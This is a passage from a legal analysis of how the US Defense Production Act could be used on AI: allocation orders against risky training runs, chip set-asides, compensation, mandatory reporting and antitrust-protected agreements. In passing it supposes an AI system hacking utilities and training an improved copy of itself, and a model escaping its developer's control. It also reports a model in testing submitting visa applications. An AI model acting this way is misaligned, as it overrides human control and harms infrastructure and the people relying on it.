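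## Can allocation move computing power away from a risky training run?

Allocation is the closest thing in the Act to a power to stop a training run. A priority rating only puts an official's order ahead of the developer's, while an allocation order lets the official decide what the developer, or the company that owns its machines, may do with them. The Act's wording is broad enough to give the government a real argument in court, but its case would be much stronger for moving a cluster to defense work than for leaving it idle. Reserving new chips would do little about a run on chips the developer already has.

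### What an allocation order can do

Section 101(a)(2) lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The DPAS rules, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide for three kinds of order:

- A **set-aside** makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. A chip supplier might have to leave a tenth of next quarter's accelerators unsold.
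- A **directive** makes a company do something or refrain from doing it. Commerce can use one to stop or reduce production, to prohibit the use of selected materials, services or facilities, or to divert them from one purpose to another.
- An **allotment** sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use, such as 20,000 accelerators for a military program.

Allocation orders are harder to refuse than rated orders, because the five grounds for refusing a rated order don't apply to them. If a company cannot fully comply with an allocation order, it must tell Commerce immediately and comply as far as it can until the department changes or cancels the order.

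Commerce's own rules also limit when and how it can allocate. It may do so only when priority ratings cannot meet national defense needs, or when using ratings to meet them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption of the economy. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Before acting, it must write a plan that states the objective, lists the resources and estimates the effect on civilian buyers. Every order must have a start date and an end date.

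Section 701 of the Act also protects small businesses, which should get a fair share of any allocated material, in proportion to what they normally receive. If small AI companies usually buy 5 percent of a supplier's accelerators and the government reserves a quarter of the output, those companies should still get roughly 5 percent of the rest.

### When the President must make the section 101(b) findings

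Section 101(b) lets the President use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

To see how the second finding works, suppose defense agencies needed a third of the country's accelerators and got them through rated orders. Some suppliers would lose most of their output to the government and others none, so a university that bought from one of the hardest-hit suppliers might get no chips. Officials could spread the loss by controlling distribution generally. The finding therefore suits a government that needs a great many chips itself, but it is an awkward fit for one that needs none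 and only wants a developer to stop using the chips it already has.

The statute requires these findings only when the President uses Title I powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview of H.R. 7688 describes them more broadly, as a condition on using Title I at all. But agencies could hardly have placed more than 2.5 million ratings in seven years if each had required a presidential finding of scarcity. The Commerce Department also reads the section narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) distinguishes general control from "a narrower use of allocations authority", which must satisfy only the department's own policy.

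An order about one developer's cluster would therefore not need the findings, because it would not control general distribution. An order reserving a quarter of all accelerators sold in the United States would almost certainly need them. The Secretary of Commerce would make the findings in writing and send them through two White House advisers to the President for approval. Under Davidson's proposed text for H.R. 7688, the President would also need a declared emergency.

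It is unclear whether section 101(b) requires findings for cloud computing. The section mentions only materials, so it might not cover an order making every cloud company reserve a tenth of its machine time, which could count as an allocation of services. But the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary to the use" of a product, and renting out time on a chip could fit that phrase. Commerce also inserted "[or service]" after the word "material" when it explained the findings in 2014, so careful officials would make the findings before issuing such an order.

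### From copper to face masks

The allocation power began as a way to manage wartime shortages. According to *Walter Brown & Sons, Inc. v. Bowles*, the Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the President allocate a material once he was satisfied that defense requirements would cause a shortage of it. Congress reused much of this wording in section 101(a)(2) but left out the shortage condition.

During the Korean War, the Truman administration used the new allocation power mainly for metals. Its Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, covered steel, copper and aluminum. Agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs would need in the next quarter. Officials compared the totals with expected supply and gave each program an allotment to pass on to its contractors. The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, also barred manufacturers from using copper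 in a long list of civilian products. Those bans show that officials once read the Act as allowing them to forbid particular uses of a material, though their aim was to save copper for weapons.

After the war, the power was hardly used. Neenan and Nicastro cite one continuing use, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951. Airlines commit aircraft for the military to call on in a crisis, and in return they get preference for carrying the military's peacetime passengers and cargo. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security could find no record of having allocated anything in decades, and it expected to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

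FEMA's pandemic rule *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) took effect on April 7 of that year and barred companies from exporting five kinds of protective equipment, including N95 respirators and surgical gloves, without the agency's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it for export, return it for domestic use or buy some of it with a rated order. American manufacturers with export agreements in place since January 1 were generally exempt if they had distributed at least 80 percent of their domestic production of the item in the United States over the previous year.

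President Trump had already made the section 101(b) findings for health supplies, and FEMA skipped the usual public comment period because of the emergency. The agency was therefore able to restrict owners' use of their own goods within days of receiving the President's instructions. However, there was another use for the masks, since American hospitals were short of them.

Neenan and Nicastro's 2023 report overlooks the mask order when it states that no President had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, because it relies on a government report covering 2017. Commerce itself used allocation again in August 2026, when it reserved tungsten waste and battery scrap for American buyers. Neither the mask order nor the Commerce order required a company to leave its own equipment unused.

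### The argument for stopping a run

Suppose a developer has started a training run on 100,000 accelerators in its own data center in Texas, and the run has 90 days left. Federal officials believe that the finished model could help criminals break into water systems, and the developer refuses to pause. To stop the run by allocation, the government would have to establish five points:

1. Computing power is a material, a service or a facility.
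2. It is scarce, at least for national defense purposes.
3. Stopping this run would promote the national defense.
4. An allocation order may forbid a use as well as reserve a supply.
5. The government can enforce the order in time.

The point about materials and facilities is the easiest, since accelerators are materials under the Act and a data center is a facility. The government's order can cover the chips and building that a training run needs, even though the run itself is an activity and can't be allocated. The government would not have to show that the developer sells computing time, though it might have to for a rated order.

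Section 101(a)(2) does not mention scarcity, so an order confined to one cluster would not need a scarcity finding under the statute. But Commerce's rules allow allocation only if priority ratings would leave defense needs unmet or badly disrupt the economy. The danger of a training run does not depend on a chip shortage, so the developer could argue that the government has enough accelerators and merely wants these ones switched off.

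Officials could reply that their testers need a large linked cluster at once and that no cloud company has one free, which would be a good answer if true. If a rated order for cloud time could meet the need, though, Commerce's rules would require the department to try that first. Commerce could change its rules, but doing so during a dispute would give the developer's lawyers another point to challenge.

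Whether stopping the run promotes the national defense is partly a question of fact, and judges would probably defer to the President's view of the danger. He would have to act on uncertain evidence, because the finished model can't be tested before training ends. Officials might rely on the developer's previous model or on a partly trained copy of the new one. The developer could answer that stopping an American run weakens the country by letting foreign competitors catch up, but a court is unlikely to weigh that risk against the danger of the model.

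The legal case is harder for the government to make, because the Act defines national defense as a list of programs and activities, and a ban on one company's training run is not obviously either. Officials should connect the order to an approved program, such as one that protects water systems from cyberattack, and explain how the order would help it.

### Can an order forbid a use?

This is the weakest of the five points. To allocate something usually means to share it out. If Commerce took 100,000 accelerators away from a developer and left them idle, it would not have allocated them to anyone. But Commerce's rules expressly allow a directive to prohibit the use of materials or facilities, and the copper bans of the 1950s were issued under the same statute.

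The nearest precedent is the wartime closure of American gold mines, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, exempting small ones. The rest had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop nearly everything except maintenance. The board wanted to conserve equipment and was under pressure to free skilled miners for copper and other metals that the war effort needed more than gold.

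When the owners sued for compensation, the judges of the Court of Claims disagreed about what the board could lawfully do. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones, dissenting, conceded that the direct command to close the mines was invalid because the statute did not authorize it. But he thought the order's ban on their using critical materials was a proper use of the allocation power and would have closed the mines anyway. A dissent has limited weight, but his distinction suggests that Commerce would do better to forbid the use of named accelerators for a named purpose than to order an AI developer to stop its run.

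In another relevant case, *L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a fuel oil dealer in Washington. Officials had cut off the dealer's supply after finding that it acquired and distributed oil in violation of rationing rules. The Court held that the power to allocate materials included the power to withhold them from such a dealer. The trial court had distinguished orders that protect the public in future from orders that punish past conduct. Officials dealing with a developer should therefore justify their order by what the training run is about to produce, rather than by promises the developer has already broken.

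But the Supreme Court also warned that the case would have been quite different if officials had cut the dealer off for reasons unrelated to allocating oil or distributing it efficiently. A developer could build its defense on that warning. An official who fears a dangerous model is objecting to the product rather than to inefficient use of accelerators, and the Act does not regulate product safety.

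The government's best answer would be to name a competing use. Commerce could divert the cluster for 90 days to a federal laboratory that needed to test the developer's existing models, and the training run would stop because the machines were busy. A judge might suspect that the testing was a pretext. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, the mine owners had a similar suspicion, and the Court of Claims agreed that the board's real aim was to move miners to other mines. The Supreme Court nevertheless treated the closure as an ordinary measure to manage wartime resources, over Justice Harlan's dissent. That result helps the government, but the case arose during a world war and a real shortage of equipment.

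### Could the government enforce the order in time?

Timing favors the government at first, because an allocation order binds the company as soon as Commerce issues it, with no period for accepting or rejecting it. If the developer ignored the order, the government could ask a court for an injunction. A run with 90 days left allows enough time for that, provided officials already know about it. They might find out through the Act's information powers.

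Enforcement would be even easier if the developer rents its machines. Commerce could address the directive to the cloud company, which can turn off a customer's access in minutes. Section 707 would protect the company from a lawsuit by that customer, and it has less reason than the developer to risk a criminal charge over the model.

The criminal fine alone would not deter a large developer. If computing time costs $2 per accelerator-hour, a round figure for illustration, running the Texas cluster costs $200,000 an hour, or $432 million over 90 days. The Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would pay for three minutes of the run, and the $200,000 that general sentencing law appears to allow for a company would pay for one hour. Another part of that law permits a fine of twice the offender's gain, but prosecutors would have to prove the amount. An injunction would be a greater threat, because a judge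 can impose daily fines for contempt and keep raising them until the company obeys.

A company that obeyed an allocation order could still continue the training run later or abroad. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a hardware failure. A run that stopped on day 60 could resume from the last copy on the day the order ended. The developer might also send that copy to a data center abroad and continue there. The order could forbid this if the developer were an American company, but an American court would struggle to supervise a foreign site, and could not do so if a separate foreign company took over the work.

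### A direct order about one cluster

Of the three ways to use Title I against a training run, only a directive about the cluster itself reaches chips already installed. It would also be precise, because the developer could keep using its machines to serve customers and no other company would lose anything.

A directive to a single developer appears to conflict with Commerce's rules, which require the department to spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and not to take a disproportionate share of the market from anyone. Commerce could answer that the rule protects suppliers of a resource and that the developer is a user of it. It could also write a general order forbidding anyone to use more than 50,000 accelerators for a single training run during the next six months.

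A general order would be fairer, but it would stop every large training run in the country, including those that raised no concerns, and developers would have a stronger major questions argument against it. It might also count as control of the general distribution of accelerators, in which case the President would have to make the section 101(b) findings.

Either version would have to define the forbidden use. That line is hard to draw because developers also improve finished models with further training and run existing models extensively to produce data for the next one. If the order forbade only "training a new model", a developer could call its work an update to an old one. If it forbade all training, it would also stop a hospital from training a small imaging model. A limit on the total number of calculations would be clearer, but a developer could split its work into several runs below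 the limit and combine some of the results.

### Set-asides and the arithmetic of delay

Commerce could instead slow every developer by reserving new chips for the government. The size of the slowdown would depend on how fast the supply of chips is growing. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

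Suppose that growth continues and the government takes a fixed share *f* of all new computing power. If monthly sales start at *S*, they reach *S* × 2^(t/9) after *t* months, of which private buyers get the share 1 − *f*. Private buyers are back to receiving *S* a month when 2^(t/9) × (1 − *f*) = 1. Solving for *t* gives the delay:

delay in months = 9 × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

If the government took half, private buyers would wait one doubling, or nine months, for the quantity they would otherwise have received today. Taking a tenth would delay them by less than six weeks.

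This formula concerns new purchases. The effect on buyers' total stock of chips is smaller, since they keep the ones they already have. If past sales grew at the same rate and every chip still works, buyers' total computing power would normally double in nine months, but it would take eleven months if a quarter of new chips went to the government.

For comparison, the last column below shows what would happen to a run with 90 days left if a directive took away the same share of the Texas cluster, assuming training slows in proportion to the machines lost.

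| Share taken | Delay to new purchases | Delay in doubling the total that buyers own | Extra time for the Texas run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.7 months | 10 days |
| 25% | 3.7 months | 2.0 months | 30 days |
| 50% | 9.0 months | 5.3 months | 90 days |

A set-aside would not affect the Texas run that officials are worried about this month, because the developer already has its accelerators. This is the method's biggest weakness. A set-aside could delay a run planned for next year, for which the developer expects to need chips that haven't been made yet.

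The formula also assumes that private buyers share the loss equally. A rich developer could avoid any delay by outbidding universities and smaller companies for the remaining supply, or by renting capacity from them. The small-business provision would limit this only a little. The order would also bind only suppliers within American reach. If they sold 80 percent of the world's computing power and Commerce reserved a quarter of that, the order would take 20 percent of the world's supply and the average delay would be 2.9 months. Buyers who could get chips from the remaining suppliers might wait less.

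Other assumptions could change these estimates in either direction. Supply might grow more slowly than it has, which would make each delay longer. If it doubled every 18 months, all the delays in purchases would be twice as long. But developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computing power, so a delay in chips would delay what models can do by less time. Developers might also buy chips early if they expected a set-aside. Section 102 of the Act forbids people to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond the reasonable demands of business, and health officials used it for protective equipment in 2020. It would be hard to apply to a company that is using its accelerators to train a model.

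Keeping a set-aside in place also costs money, because it reserves chips for rated orders that somebody has to place and pay for. For the supplier in the earlier example, which delivers 60,000 accelerators a quarter, a 25 percent set-aside would reserve 15,000. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $45,000 for each installed H100, the government would spend $675 million in the quarter at this one supplier. If the government had no budget for the chips and let the set-aside lapse, the supplier would sell them to the waiting private buyers, who would quickly catch up.

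### Filling the queue with rated orders

Officials could get much the same effect without an allocation order by placing enough rated orders to push private buyers back. If the rated orders took a steady 25 percent of supply, the formula would give the same delay of 3.7 months. A single large order would delay everyone behind it once. A supplier that makes 20,000 accelerators a month would take a month and a half to fill an order for 30,000, or slightly less if its output was growing. That order would cost the government about $1.35 billion at the same price.

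This method avoids the argument over what "allocate" means and needs no plan under the allocation rules. But each order must support an approved program, and a buyer may not use a rating to get more than it needs. An agency that bought 30,000 accelerators to keep them from a developer, then left them unused, would break the rules that made its order binding. The method is legitimate only if the government wants the chips for another purpose and the delay to private developers is a side effect.

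It is also a poor way to target one company, because the supplier or cloud provider chooses which unrated customers must wait and may protect the developer the government is worried about. To make the provider take machines from a particular run, Commerce would have to issue a directive, which would again raise the legal arguments about forbidding a use.

### Seizure

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the war in Korea. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. The Defense Production Act then still contained Title II, which allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions, but Truman had not used it. The majority found that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized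 the seizure.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion is now the usual guide in such cases. It describes a President's power as strongest when he acts with the authority of Congress, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain in between. If section 101(a)(2) covers an order about a cluster, the President's power is in the strongest category. If it does not, the order would be very hard to defend, because Congress has since repealed the requisition power and a court could easily read the repeal as a refusal to allow such orders.

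The government should therefore not take over the developer's computers. It can argue that a directive is an allocation if the developer keeps possession of its data center and the directive restricts one use of it. If officials locked the developer out and ran the servers themselves, they would be doing what Title II used to permit.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A claim for payment would usually not stop an order, since a developer can sue afterwards. But the possible cost might make officials hesitate.

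The gold mine case is encouraging for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing, even though the order lasted until June 1945, because the board had not occupied or used the mines or taken possession of their equipment. The government had estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. Justice Harlan thought the closure was a temporary taking that required payment. An order that stopped a training run for 90 days and let the developer use its accelerators for other work would be much milder than closing a mine for almost three years.

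However, the Supreme Court also stressed the demands of war, and it has since developed a more detailed test for restrictions on the use of property. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), judges consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A developer that had borrowed billions of dollars to build a training cluster could say that the order defeated the purpose of the investment. The government would reply that the delay was short and that the cluster could still earn money.

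Courts have required compensation when the government used the property itself. In 1943 the government took over a coal mine and ran it to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, and the owner recovered the part of its operating losses that the government had caused. The court had earlier ordered payment to a paper company that lost its water power during the First World War, when the government requisitioned all the electricity that a neighboring power company could make. Diverting the Texas cluster to a federal laboratory is closer to these cases than to that of the gold mines.

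Assigning the cluster to another use makes the order look more like a genuine allocation, but it also makes compensation more likely. Ninety days on 100,000 accelerators would cost $432 million at the price assumed above. The simplest solution is for the government to pay the ordinary price by combining the directive with a rated order, but a testing office that needs only 5,000 accelerators would have no use for the other 95,000.

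Set-asides have a similar problem if the government does not pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop to a reserve without just compensation. Commerce's set-asides are legally safer because the supplier keeps the chips until the government buys them. A supplier would have a stronger claim to compensation if it had to hold accelerators for months and the government never bought them, especially since chips quickly lose value as newer ones are released.

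### A power for emergencies

Baker, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks allocation may be more appropriate "at a moment of emergency" than as a routine tool. His two examples are an armed conflict and a foreign country's breakthrough in AI that creates a decisive security advantage. In both, the government would most likely want to use more American computing power for defense work. Neither is a reason to leave a cluster idle, and a foreign breakthrough might make officials less willing to stop an American run.

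Baker also expects a developer to argue that the power has lapsed through disuse. This argument was always weak, because American courts rarely treat a statute as dead just because nobody has used it, and the orders of 2020 and 2026 have made it weaker. He suggests that, before a crisis, the executive branch ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel what the wording permits, and that Congress give more guidance. He observes that Presidents may hesitate to use the power precisely because its wording is so broad.

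The government would have its strongest case for ordering a run stopped if the computers themselves were part of the danger. Suppose an AI system had broken into electric utilities' networks and was using a rented cluster to train an improved copy of itself. Cutting off that cluster would directly protect critical infrastructure, the cloud company would probably cooperate, and the order could end when engineers had regained control. The government would have a much weaker case if it only feared that next year's model might be able to do such things.

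## Gathering information from developers and letting them cooperate

Two powers in Title VII of the Act could make its other powers more useful for AI. Section 705 lets the government compel companies to answer questions. Officials need this because they must know where computing power is before they can prioritize or allocate it. Section 708 gives competitors a defense against antitrust law when they coordinate at the government's request, so developers could discuss testing or delaying models together with less fear of a lawsuit. The government has used section 705 on AI developers once, under President Biden, and has not yet sponsored a section 708 agreement on AI.

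### What section 705 allows

Under section 705 of the Act, the President can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its premises or property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, which expressly includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

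The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the act's information-gathering power mainly for surveys. When the armed forces, NASA or another agency asks for a study of an industry, the bureau sends companies questions about their employees, finances, suppliers and research. A company must answer even if it has never worked for the government.

Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. They must keep a company's answers confidential if it asks, unless the President determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. A company that willfully refuses to answer commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, and a court can enforce a subpoena by punishing the company for contempt.

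The inspection power could let officials visit a data center and count its accelerators. If the owner refused, officials would probably need a warrant, because the Supreme Court required one for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It is less clear whether inspecting a developer's "property" could include running its model to test it. The word "inspection" fits looking at something better than using it, so testers would have a stronger legal basis with a rated order or the developer's consent.

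### Biden's reporting requirement

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary to require two kinds of report. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Companies developing or planning a "dual-use foundation model" had to report on:

- their training activities, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
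- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave

A dual-use foundation model was a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

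The order set numerical thresholds to apply until the U.S. Department of Commerce could write its own. In September 2024 the department proposed modest changes to them in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

| What triggered a report | October 2023 order | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 calculations | The same |
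| Training mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 calculations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 calculations a second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 calculations a second, with links above 300 gigabits a second |

An H100 accelerator can perform roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, the same number as in the Texas example. If training used 40 percent of their maximum speed, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

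On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Boak reported three days later that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials might have struggled to compare results between developers. Commerce later estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that virtually every model then in use fell below 10^26 calculations, so many of the early answers were probably about plans rather than existing models.

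The proposed rule would have turned this single survey into a continuing duty. Companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of any large training run or cluster, including any planned for the next six months. They would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. Commerce estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to report.

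Quarterly notices could have missed a fast run. Suppose a developer filed its notice on April 15, decided in May to train a new model, and started on June 1. At the speed calculated above, it would pass 10^26 calculations by the end of June, before the next notice was due on July 15. Officials who suspected such a run could have used a subpoena to ask about it sooner.

### What happened after Trump revoked the order

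President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Commerce had not finalized the proposed rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

The revocation left in place both section 705 and Commerce's authority to use it, which comes from President Obama's 2012 order on the Act. The department could therefore send developers another survey without a new executive order while the Act remained in force. To require regular reports by rule, it would normally have to invite public comments again.

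Trump instead chose a voluntary system. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not mention the Defense Production Act, and it rules out using the framework to create a mandatory license. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered.

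Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. A White House task force then said that all AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models, but named no penalty for failing to do so (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). If officials connected the reports to administering the Act, they could use Section 705 to penalize companies that refused to report, but not to make them fix the problem.

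The section might also support some proposals from outside groups. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Commerce already asks about research and development in its surveys, so asking how much of that work AI does would not be a big change.

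### Does section 705 cover AI safety?

Critics of Biden's order argued that he had turned a power to study production into a power to supervise a technology. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Section 705 covers only information needed for the Act, and that Presidents have generally used the Act to get more of something tangible, such as minerals or masks. Mehra added that AI was not in short supply, and concluded that the reports would mainly help officials write future regulations.

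Other parts of the order support that suspicion. In a section on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models (Federal Register, 2023). Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public, which sounds more like product regulation than a survey of industry.

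The government replied that officials cannot understand the defense industry without understanding AI. Commerce argued that manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, since a faulty one could cause a fatal accident, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Test results on biological weapons or hacking would show what the country might have to defend itself against.

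This reply is convincing for computing clusters, because asking where they are and how powerful they are is much like asking where shipyards are and how many ships they can build. It is also convincing for security, because a model that foreign spies can steal or sabotage is poorly suited to a weapons system. Mehra nearly concedes this point, suggesting that courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries could exploit.

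Whether the government can demand the results of safety tests is harder to decide. A test of whether a model can help terrorists make a pathogen concerns homeland security, which the Act includes in national defense. The order's reporting section dealt mostly with security. Mehra objects to the order's aims on discrimination, labeling and lost jobs, but these come from its general introduction and principles. The government would have a weaker argument if it demanded every test result indefinitely, including those with no plausible link to defense. Even then, section 705 would only let officials learn about the model, not set a safety standard or block a release.

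No court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked it. Mehra thought judges might apply the major questions doctrine, partly because compliance could be expensive and delay new products. But Commerce estimated 330 hours of paperwork, and even several times that would be a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 accelerators. Mehra also relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced strikers. That precedent is of limited help because the court found that Clinton's order conflicted with labor law, and Biden's critics could point to no similar conflict.

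### How a voluntary agreement works

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Developers that agreed among themselves to postpone more powerful models could therefore face prosecution or private lawsuits for triple damages, even if they wanted to prevent a disaster.

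Section 708 offers a way around this, in six steps:

1. The President finds that there may be a direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it.
2. The President can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the agreement's sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to begin.
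3. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after a public comment period. FEMA already has such rules, which other agencies have used.
4. The sponsor holds meetings with the companies and antitrust officials. The public gets at least seven days' notice and may attend, unless the discussion involves matters such as classified information or trade secrets.
5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition, or with no agreement at all.
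6. The companies carry out the agreement for up to five years, which officials can renew. A federal employee attends their meetings, and either the sponsor or the Attorney General can end the agreement at any time.

A company that follows these rules has a defense to federal antitrust charges and to similar claims under state law. It must prove that its actions fell within an agreement that the government actively supervised. The defense also covers good-faith discussions while the companies are developing the agreement. In an emergency, section 708 also protects a company from some breach of contract claims.

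The procedure can be slow. In March 2020 Trump authorized voluntary agreements on medical supplies for the pandemic, but FEMA's agreement with manufacturers and distributors did not take effect until August 17, nearly five months later. The President can skip the early consultation with antitrust officials after an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure. This exception might help if an AI system had already disabled part of the power grid, but not if officials were trying to prevent such an attack.

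### The June 2026 munitions finding

Trump made such a finding about munitions on June 11. In his memorandum, published in the Federal Register (2026), he said that limited capacity, fragile supply chains, long waits for parts and other bottlenecks threaten the supply of missiles and other weapons. He delegated the power to make agreements to the Secretary of War, who must still consult the antitrust authorities.

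Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, had spent nine months pushing for it. He wanted to present suppliers with problems and let them work together on solutions, or "essentially collude" (Roque, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, 2026). The scarcest parts included rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026). Rival missile makers might, for example, compare their orders for rocket motors and agree which were most urgent.

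The finding did not create an agreement or require any company to join one. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) said it was unclear what the agreements would add to the Pentagon's existing talks with contractors. The munitions finding is only a partial precedent for AI safety, because its aim is to help companies produce more.

### Pooling computing power for safety tests

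If five developers each agreed to lend a federal testing office 1,000 accelerators for 13 weeks, the office would get the 5,000 it wanted in the earlier example without placing a rated order. At $2 per accelerator-hour, each developer would give up about $4.4 million of computing time.

The President could base the finding on the danger that criminals will use new models to attack water systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could sponsor the agreement. But the Attorney General might refuse to approve it on the grounds that the companies don't need one. Lending computers to the government does little harm to competition. Courts also tend to treat joint research leniently, and a 1984 law limits the damages against participants who notify the antitrust authorities.

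An agreement would be more useful if the developers also needed to share sensitive information. To divide up the tests sensibly, they might need to tell each other when they expected to finish their next models and what those models could do. As competitors, they could also use this information to coordinate prices or release dates. Under section 708, officials could supervise the exchange, or let only the federal office see each company's plans.

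### Jointly delaying a training run

The antitrust defense would matter most for a joint delay, because each developer might be willing to wait but afraid that its rivals would use the time to overtake it. For example, four developers might agree not to begin any training run above 10^27 calculations for 90 days while electric utilities repair thousands of flaws that existing models have found in the software that runs them.

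The link to national defense is reasonably clear, because the delay would give the utilities time to protect critical infrastructure. Section 708 covers agreements that "help provide for the national defense" and does not require them to produce anything, although a developer could object that the Act exists to increase production. An open-ended pause until scientists understood AI better would be harder to justify.

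The harder test is whether a less restrictive agreement would work. The Attorney General might ask why the developers could not train their models on schedule and postpone only the release, which would protect the utilities from most criminals with less harm to competition. The developers would need a specific answer, such as evidence that foreign spies could steal a model during training or that it might escape the company's control before release.

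They would also need a way to catch cheating. Under section 705, Commerce could require each participant to report its large clusters and planned runs, and could inspect the data centers. Monthly reports would be safer than quarterly ones, since a cluster ten times as large as the one in Texas could finish a run of 10^27 calculations in 29 days. The government could end the antitrust protection if a company broke its promise, but section 708 sets no penalty for leaving an agreement.

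Some developers might support a delay because it would protect their lead over smaller rivals. The antitrust officials at the meetings could insist on a short pause with a fixed end date, and the defense does not cover companies whose real purpose is to violate antitrust law. Section 708 does not override foreign competition law, so developers that sell in Europe might still need clearance there. The agreement also wouldn't bind a company that refused to join. If a fifth developer went ahead with its run, the other four might abandon the delay, unless officials could persuade it to wait or were prepared to try a disputed allocation order.

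## How Title III money works and where it has gone

Title III lets the government pay for new capacity, whereas the Act's other powers mostly redistribute what companies already own or make. In 2026 officials used Title III mainly for energy, partly on the grounds that AI needs more electricity. But most of the projects they chose will add little or no power for data centers.

### Loans, purchases and installed equipment

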